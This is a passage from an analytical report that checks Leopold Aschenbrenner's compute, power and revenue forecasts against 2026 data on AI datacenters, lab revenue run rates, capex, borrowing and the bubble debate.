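| New Carlisle (Amazon) | 0.82 million | 1.04 GW | $39 billion | Anthropic |

The table's cost for Colossus 2 is a rough calculation. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the cost at $35.8 billion in August, when the site had 946 MW, and the calculation assumes the same cost per megawatt for the capacity SpaceX has added since. The New Carlisle cost comes from Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*.

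Both Colossus 2 and Abilene match the forecast on chips, power and cost. Abilene is very close, with 1.02 million H100-equivalents and about 1.2 GW of power including cooling. It cost about $31 billion, compared with the $27 billion implied by Aschenbrenner's assumptions. These are estimates, and Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says that about one in five of its power figures is probably off by more than a factor of 1.4. But an error of that size would change a site's figure by only about 0.15 orders of magnitude, or less than four months of growth on Aschenbrenner's trend.

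The timing is also close to Aschenbrenner's forecast. Epoch AI finds that SpaceX's first Colossus site reached 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024, and that Colossus 2 passed 1 million around the middle of 2026. The record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Aschenbrenner assumed 3.2-fold. The June 2025 audit had found single clusters lagging behind his forecast, but they have since caught up.

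### Why a site is not a training run

A site's capacity is an upper limit on what one training run there can use. Three companies share Colossus 2, and SpaceX has rented all of the first Colossus to Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*. Epoch AI also counts buildings up to about 10 km apart as one datacenter, whether or not a network connects them. Even a developer with a site to itself will use some of the chips for inference and smaller experiments.

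Abilene is the better test because OpenAI is its only user. Oracle says OpenAI trained its Astra-6 model there. But Abilene had only about half a million H100-equivalents until September 2026, and the training run probably used well under a million. If so, the largest known sites are on schedule, but the largest training runs at them may be some months behind.

However, if several sites used for one training run count as a single cluster, the largest cluster could be bigger than any site in the table.

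### The 2028 forecast and New Mexico

Aschenbrenner's forecast for 2028 is 10 million H100-equivalents. Stargate's campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, is one of the largest sites now under construction, and no part of it is operating yet. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that it will have 5.1 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2028, at a cost of $66 billion.

The site would have about half the computing power in the forecast, a shortfall of log₁₀(10 ÷ 5.1) = 0.29 orders of magnitude. At Aschenbrenner's growth rate of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, the site would be 0.29 ÷ 0.5 = 0.58 years behind, or about seven months, which is within his margin of error.

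The delay is longer on a stricter reading. Aschenbrenner's trend starts in August 2022, so his 10 million would be due in August 2028. The trend passes 5.1 million around January 2028, which puts New Mexico almost a year late. Epoch AI's completion date is cautious, though. A stormwater permit gives the end of 2027, and Epoch AI added a year because of the state of the site. If the builders met the permit's date anyway, they would be on the trend.

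These projections can also change quickly. In October 2026 Epoch AI cut its projection for another large site, in Cedar Rapids, from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million. A site that nobody has started yet could also overtake the New Mexico site. SpaceX began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025 and had more than 1 million H100-equivalents there 16 months later.

New Mexico is much further behind on power. With cooling, it would draw about 2.2 GW, around a fifth of the 10 GW in the forecast. That is because it will get later chips, which do more computing per watt. Abilene needs about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, a little above Aschenbrenner's assumption of 1, but New Mexico should need only about 0.43. At that rate, even the full 10 million H100-equivalents would take 4.3 GW.

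In Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner wrote that if efficiency improved unexpectedly, he would expect developers to use the same power and get more computing from it. They don't seem to be doing that at the New Mexico site, so his power forecast for 2028 looks too high. This matters less for his argument about AGI, which depends on computing, than for his claims about how many power plants the country would need.

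The New Mexico site would also cost $66 billion, less than half of the roughly $150 billion that Aschenbrenner's assumptions imply for 2028. Most of the gap comes from the site being half the size he assumed, and the rest from Epoch AI expecting computing to be slightly cheaper than he did.

### How far away the trillion-dollar cluster is

If the record for computing capacity at one site kept doubling every seven months, it would reach the forecast's 100 million H100-equivalents around mid-2030, on schedule. But current public plans are for much slower growth. That trend would reach about 17 million at the end of 2028, more than three times what Epoch AI projects for New Mexico.

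Power capacity at the largest single site has grown more slowly than Aschenbrenner expected. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record doubles every ten months, which means it grows about 2.3-fold a year. The 99 datacenters that Epoch AI tracks have a combined capacity of about 20 GW, including cooling, which is a fifth of what he forecast for one cluster in 2030.

The Ohio campus is the closest anyone has come to signing a contract for a trillion-dollar cluster. According to Deutscher, the Wall Street Journal reported that it would hold hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. The campus would reach 10 GW in 2032, about four years after the 2028 date Aschenbrenner forecast, though with far more efficient chips than he assumed. A developer could still start something larger, since the fastest sites take less than two years to build. But a 100 GW cluster in 2030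 would need ten times the power of the Ohio campus, two years before that campus is due to be finished.

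## Revenue, borrowing and the bubble objection

Skeptics can accept all of these spending figures and still call the boom a bubble. SiliconANGLE's *Forecasting the AI bubble* (2026) states the objection that AI can transform the economy and still attract more capital than it can repay. The bubble could burst even if the technology succeeds, if companies add capacity faster than paying customers appear and lenders and shareholders stop covering the difference.

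A bust in 2027 would cast doubt on Aschenbrenner's figures for 2028 and 2030, and on his view that revenue would justify the spending. His 2027 figure might still prove right, because companies order chips and buildings well in advance. A bust that year would also come too late to affect the roughly $730 billion that the four largest companies are spending in 2026.

### Railways and telecoms

Two of Aschenbrenner's own precedents illustrate the objection: British railways in the 1840s, and the nearly $1 trillion in today's dollars that telecoms companies invested between 1996 and 2001. Both buildouts happened, but they ruined many investors. British railway shares lost more than half their value between their 1845 peak and 1850. WorldCom and Global Crossing, which had built huge fiber-optic networks, went bankrupt in 2002. The AI critic Ed Zitron (2026) notes in *AI Had Better Work Out* that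 the NASDAQ 100, an index of mostly technology shares, fell 77% from its peak.

British railway construction kept growing for about two years after share prices peaked, because Parliament had already authorized the lines and shareholders still owed installments on their shares. An investor who correctly forecast in 1844 how much would be spent could still have lost their savings. If AI follows the same pattern, a crash in 2027 might not reduce spending until 2028 or 2029.

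However, railways and fiber-optic cables last for decades, so later owners could use them. About 65% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networking equipment, which generally last six years, according to Fitzgerald. AI investors therefore have less time to wait for customers, and a bust would leave less usable infrastructure behind.

### The $100 billion milestone

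Aschenbrenner expected a big technology company to reach a $100 billion annual AI revenue run rate around the middle of 2026, but none appears to have done so. Anthropic and OpenAI have the most clearly identifiable AI revenue, since they sell little else.

| Company | Annual run rate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $81 billion (October 31) | AI |
| OpenAI | about $50 billion (September), or $68 billion counting partners' gross sales | AI |
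| Google Cloud | $123 billion (third quarter) | all cloud services |
| Microsoft Azure | $133 billion (third quarter) | all cloud services |
| Amazon Web Services (AWS) | $184 billion (third quarter) | all cloud services |

The cloud figures come from *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026). They include ordinary storage and computing as well as the rent that AI labs pay, so adding the rows together would count some money twice.

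AI would have to bring in 81% of Google Cloud's revenue for the business to meet the milestone, which seems unlikely. Even if AI accounted for all of Google Cloud's growth over the past year, about $62 billion annualized, it would also need to have been over 60% of revenue a year ago. Google sells AI outside its cloud business too, so the company as a whole may be closer to the milestone than Google Cloud alone.

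Microsoft looks further away. A report that Zitron links to in *The Hater's Guide To AI Debt (Part 1)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI provided about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue, and more than 7% of its total revenue, in the fiscal year to June 2026. That implies AI revenue of a bit over $30 billion for the year. It has probably grown since. dasTECHNO's AI-assisted article *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026) reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion in the following quarter. If OpenAI's share is still 70%, Microsoft's AI run rate is now about $57 billion.

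Anthropic and OpenAI's combined revenue run rate passed $100 billion around August. Anthropic had reached $65 billion at the end of July and OpenAI $40 billion in August, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). Anthropic alone would pass $100 billion in December at October's growth rate, or in late January 2027 at its average rate since July. Either date would be about half a year later than Aschenbrenner forecast.

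Part of the delay comes from Aschenbrenner's rounding. Doubling every six months from OpenAI's $2 billion in February 2024 gives $64 billion in August 2026 and doesn't reach $100 billion until around the end of the year. The same growth rate gives about $81 billion at the end of October, which matches Anthropic's revenue at that point. The rate he called naive was therefore about right for Anthropic, the leading lab, though he had based it on OpenAI.

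### What the labs' figures measure

Anthropic calculates its run rate by multiplying the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding 12 times one month's subscription revenue (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*). One strong month can raise the run rate a lot. The company's accounts show $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter, or $68 billion annualized. When a company is growing, its quarterly accounts lag behind its run rate because they include the weaker early weeks of the quarter.

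The labs may also record sales through partners differently. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 for access to a model and the cloud company keeps $20. A lab that counts as the seller records $100 of revenue and a $20 cost, which is the gross method, while a lab that counts as the seller's supplier records $80 of revenue and makes the same profit. OpenAI's $68 billion figure uses the gross method, so it is the better comparison if Anthropic also uses that method for its partner sales.

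It is debatable whether a lab can satisfy a forecast about a big technology company. On a literal reading it can't, and the forecast missed its date. But the milestone mattered to Aschenbrenner because he expected a company that reached it to invest hundreds of billions of dollars in AI, and he thought the first $10 trillion company might follow soon after. Amazon and Google have each budgeted about $200 billion for 2026 without reaching the milestone, so the spending came before the revenue that was supposed to prompt it. No company is close to $10 trillion either. Zitron puts the combined value of Nvidia, Google and Microsoft at $13.5 trillion in October.

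A lab with $100 billion of revenue could still get much of the same datacenter capacity built by signing contracts that persuade cloud companies to invest. But it is a riskier customer than Microsoft or Google because it has no older business to cover its payments if AI sales disappoint.

### Cahn's calculation

David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, has been estimating since 2023 how much revenue AI needs to justify the spending. Cahn (2026), in *AI’s $1.5T Question*, takes three steps:

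1. Start with Nvidia's projected datacenter revenue for the fourth quarter, annualized. His result implies about $375 billion.
2. Double it to include the buildings, power and everything else in a datacenter, which gives $750 billion.
3. Double it again so that the cloud company and the company selling the AI product earn a combined margin of 50%. That gives $1.5 trillion.

Cahn's estimate was $200 billion in September 2023, $600 billion in June 2024 and $840 billion in June 2025. It has probably risen again since July 2026, because Nvidia's August forecast of $108 billion for one quarter would make it $1.7 trillion. He also expects this version of the calculation to be increasingly too low, because memory prices have soared and more companies use chips that Nvidia doesn't make.

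The $1.5 trillion is the revenue that one year's capex has to earn over its whole life, though people often compare it with a single year of AI revenue. Spread over six years, it comes to $250 billion a year. Each year's capex adds its own requirement, and Cahn puts the total since ChatGPT's launch in 2022 at about $3 trillion, or $500 billion a year over six years. Anthropic and OpenAI have a combined revenue run rate of about $131 billion, roughly a quarter of that $500 billion.

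The true gap is smaller because Microsoft and Google sell their own AI products, and Meta uses AI chips to choose advertisements, which brings in money that nobody reports as AI revenue. The gap has also narrowed proportionally. When Cahn first published his estimate, OpenAI's run rate was about $1 billion, or 0.5% of the $200 billion he thought necessary. The two labs' combined run rate is now about 9% of $1.5 trillion. Cahn writes that AI coding has made the path to earning back the investment clearer, and that Anthropic's growth should leave people in awe.

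### Zitron's case

Zitron argues that companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars to make, at best, single-digit billions. Anthropic's third quarter alone refutes this as a claim about revenue, but it is stronger as a claim about profit. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, then an operating loss of $567 million in the third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the loss to that $5 billion of rented capacity.

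Ed Zitron's predictions have a poor record. In November 2024 he described Meta as "kind of a dying company". Luu found in *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?* that Meta's revenue rose 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. But as Heer (2026) points out in *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, better-qualified people have also raised concerns about the spending and about how highly investors value these companies. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, warned in July 2026 that there would be a problem if AI didn't work out. The Bank of England had warned in October 2025 that AI companies' share prices looked stretched and that the risk of a sharp market correction had increased. The four companies still increased their capex by about three quarters in the following year.

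Zitron's most useful evidence is about who a crash would hurt. Nine companies that depend on AI spending make up about 46.5% of the NASDAQ 100. Shares made up 37.9% of US household wealth in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 25.9% at the end of 2000. These figures suggest that a crash would do a lot of damage, but they aren't evidence that one is more likely.

### Cash and borrowing

The four companies' combined free cash flow fell to $62 billion in the twelve months to September 2026, from $209 billion a year earlier. Most of the fall came after June, when Fitzgerald's twelve-month figure was $151 billion. Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more in the third quarter than their operations brought in. Google's shortfall was $9.1 billion, though that included a European Commission fine and the cost of stocking chip systems for sale.

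This doesn't mean their businesses are weak. *微软 2027 财年 Q1 财报* (杨, 2026) reports that Microsoft's operations brought in $58 billion of cash in the quarter. AWS's operating profit rose 55% to $17.8 billion, and Google Cloud's more than tripled to $11.1 billion. Cloud profits look better during a boom because companies spread the cost of a server over about six years, but tripling in a year is still impressive. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told analysts, "We can fund this plan."

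Aschenbrenner is probably right about 2027, although it may take borrowing. If the four companies spent about $125 billion on capex in the last quarter of 2025, their capex over the past twelve months was roughly $640 billion and their operations brought in about $700 billion in cash. If that cash grows by 20% and capex reaches the $1 trillion that Fitzgerald thinks likely, they will be about $160 billion short, before any dividends or share buybacks. Companies this profitable can borrow that much. Aschenbrenner's figures for 2028 and 2030 would require either far more revenue or covering a shortfall that grows every year until 2030, which would be much harder.

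The fall in free cash flow fits Aschenbrenner's forecast, since he expected companies to borrow. It also makes the forecast more fragile, because the companies increasingly depend on lenders sharing his expectations.

### Promises to buy

Companies have also promised to spend far more than they have already spent. Besides its $924 billion of purchase commitments, Google had $152 billion of other obligations at the end of September, including leases that hadn't started. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase and lease commitments, nearly all for computing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). Some of Anthropic's contracts require it to pay even for capacity it doesn't use.

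About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's total falls due in the year to September 2027. That is less than its current run rate, and it had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). After that, Anthropic expects to incur another $381 billion by the end of 2030, or about $117 billion a year. It could not pay that from today's revenue, even before staff and other costs.

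Some of these deals are firmer than others. The newsletter Cape Fear Advisors reports in *Anthropic, Adding It Up* that Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under an agreement that runs to May 2029, but that either side can cancel it with 90 days' notice. A cloud company could be badly wrong to treat such an agreement as years of guaranteed income.

Suppliers are also helping to finance their own sales. Cape Fear Advisors describes a company that bought Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic. The company has about $35 billion of debt, and Broadcom, which helps make the chips, guarantees $29 billion of it. Nvidia's guarantee for OpenAI's Ohio campus works similarly. If the customer stops paying, the supplier loses future sales and also has to cover the debt it guaranteed.

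### How much of the demand is real

The companies usually reply that they can't build fast enough. Google Cloud's revenue grew 103% in a year, Azure's 48% and AWS's 39%. Microsoft's signed contracts for future business rose 73% to $677 billion, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026). These figures are good evidence that today's capacity isn't idle.

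Sold-out capacity is weaker evidence about 2028, because capacity would be sold out now whether demand was going to keep growing or level off in two years. SiliconANGLE points out that shortages of memory, power and finished sites slow construction, so it will take longer to find out whether the industry has overbuilt.

Cloud providers may also be funding some of the demand for their own services. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, which spends heavily on their clouds, and Ehsan notes that this makes it hard to tell how much cloud demand would exist without the investments. The worry seems overstated for Anthropic so far. Mowshowitz reports that it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so its spending had exceeded its revenue by only about $10 billion, and customers must have paid for most of its computing.

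OpenAI is more exposed. If it did pay Microsoft $10 billion in the third quarter, that was about 80% of a quarter's revenue at its September run rate, before it paid Oracle or its own staff. It probably needs investors' money to cover the costs that its revenue doesn't.

### Aschenbrenner's fund and his next forecast

Aschenbrenner's own fund nearly collapsed in July 2026. It had borrowed to buy AI shares, and when their prices fell, its banks demanded more collateral, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. The fund sold most of its public shares to the investment firm Citadel and lost 67% that month. It lost 65% over the quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year, which implies that it had been up about 440% at the end of June. Those returns don't include the October fall in AI shares.

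The buildout continued despite the fund's losses, with record capex at the four largest companies that quarter. But those losses show how borrowing can force an investor to sell at the worst time, even one who is right about the long run. The same could happen to datacenter builders that rely on debt, while Microsoft could wait out a bad year. Aschenbrenner has since stopped borrowing. Dina reports that he told investors, "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never."

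In the same November letter, he predicted that AI labs would pass a $1 trillion revenue run rate by the end of 2027. Anthropic and OpenAI now have a combined run rate of $131 billion, which would have to grow nearly 16% a month for 14 months to reach $1 trillion. The required growth would be somewhat lower if the starting figure included OpenAI's partner sales or other labs' revenue.

Anthropic has grown faster than that over 2026 as a whole. *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026) reports that its run rate was $9 billion at the end of 2025, so growth averaged about 25% a month until October. Most of that growth came early in the year. Since July it has averaged under 8% a month, despite 14% in October, and the company warns that growth will slow further, possibly sharply.

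If both labs grew at the pace Anthropic has kept since July, their combined run rate would be about $365 billion at the end of 2027. If the four companies spend $1 trillion in 2027, Cahn's total would by then be around $5 trillion, or over $800 billion a year over six years. Aschenbrenner's $1 trillion would cover that annual amount, but the labs' $365 billion would cover less than half, and other AI revenue would have to make up the difference.
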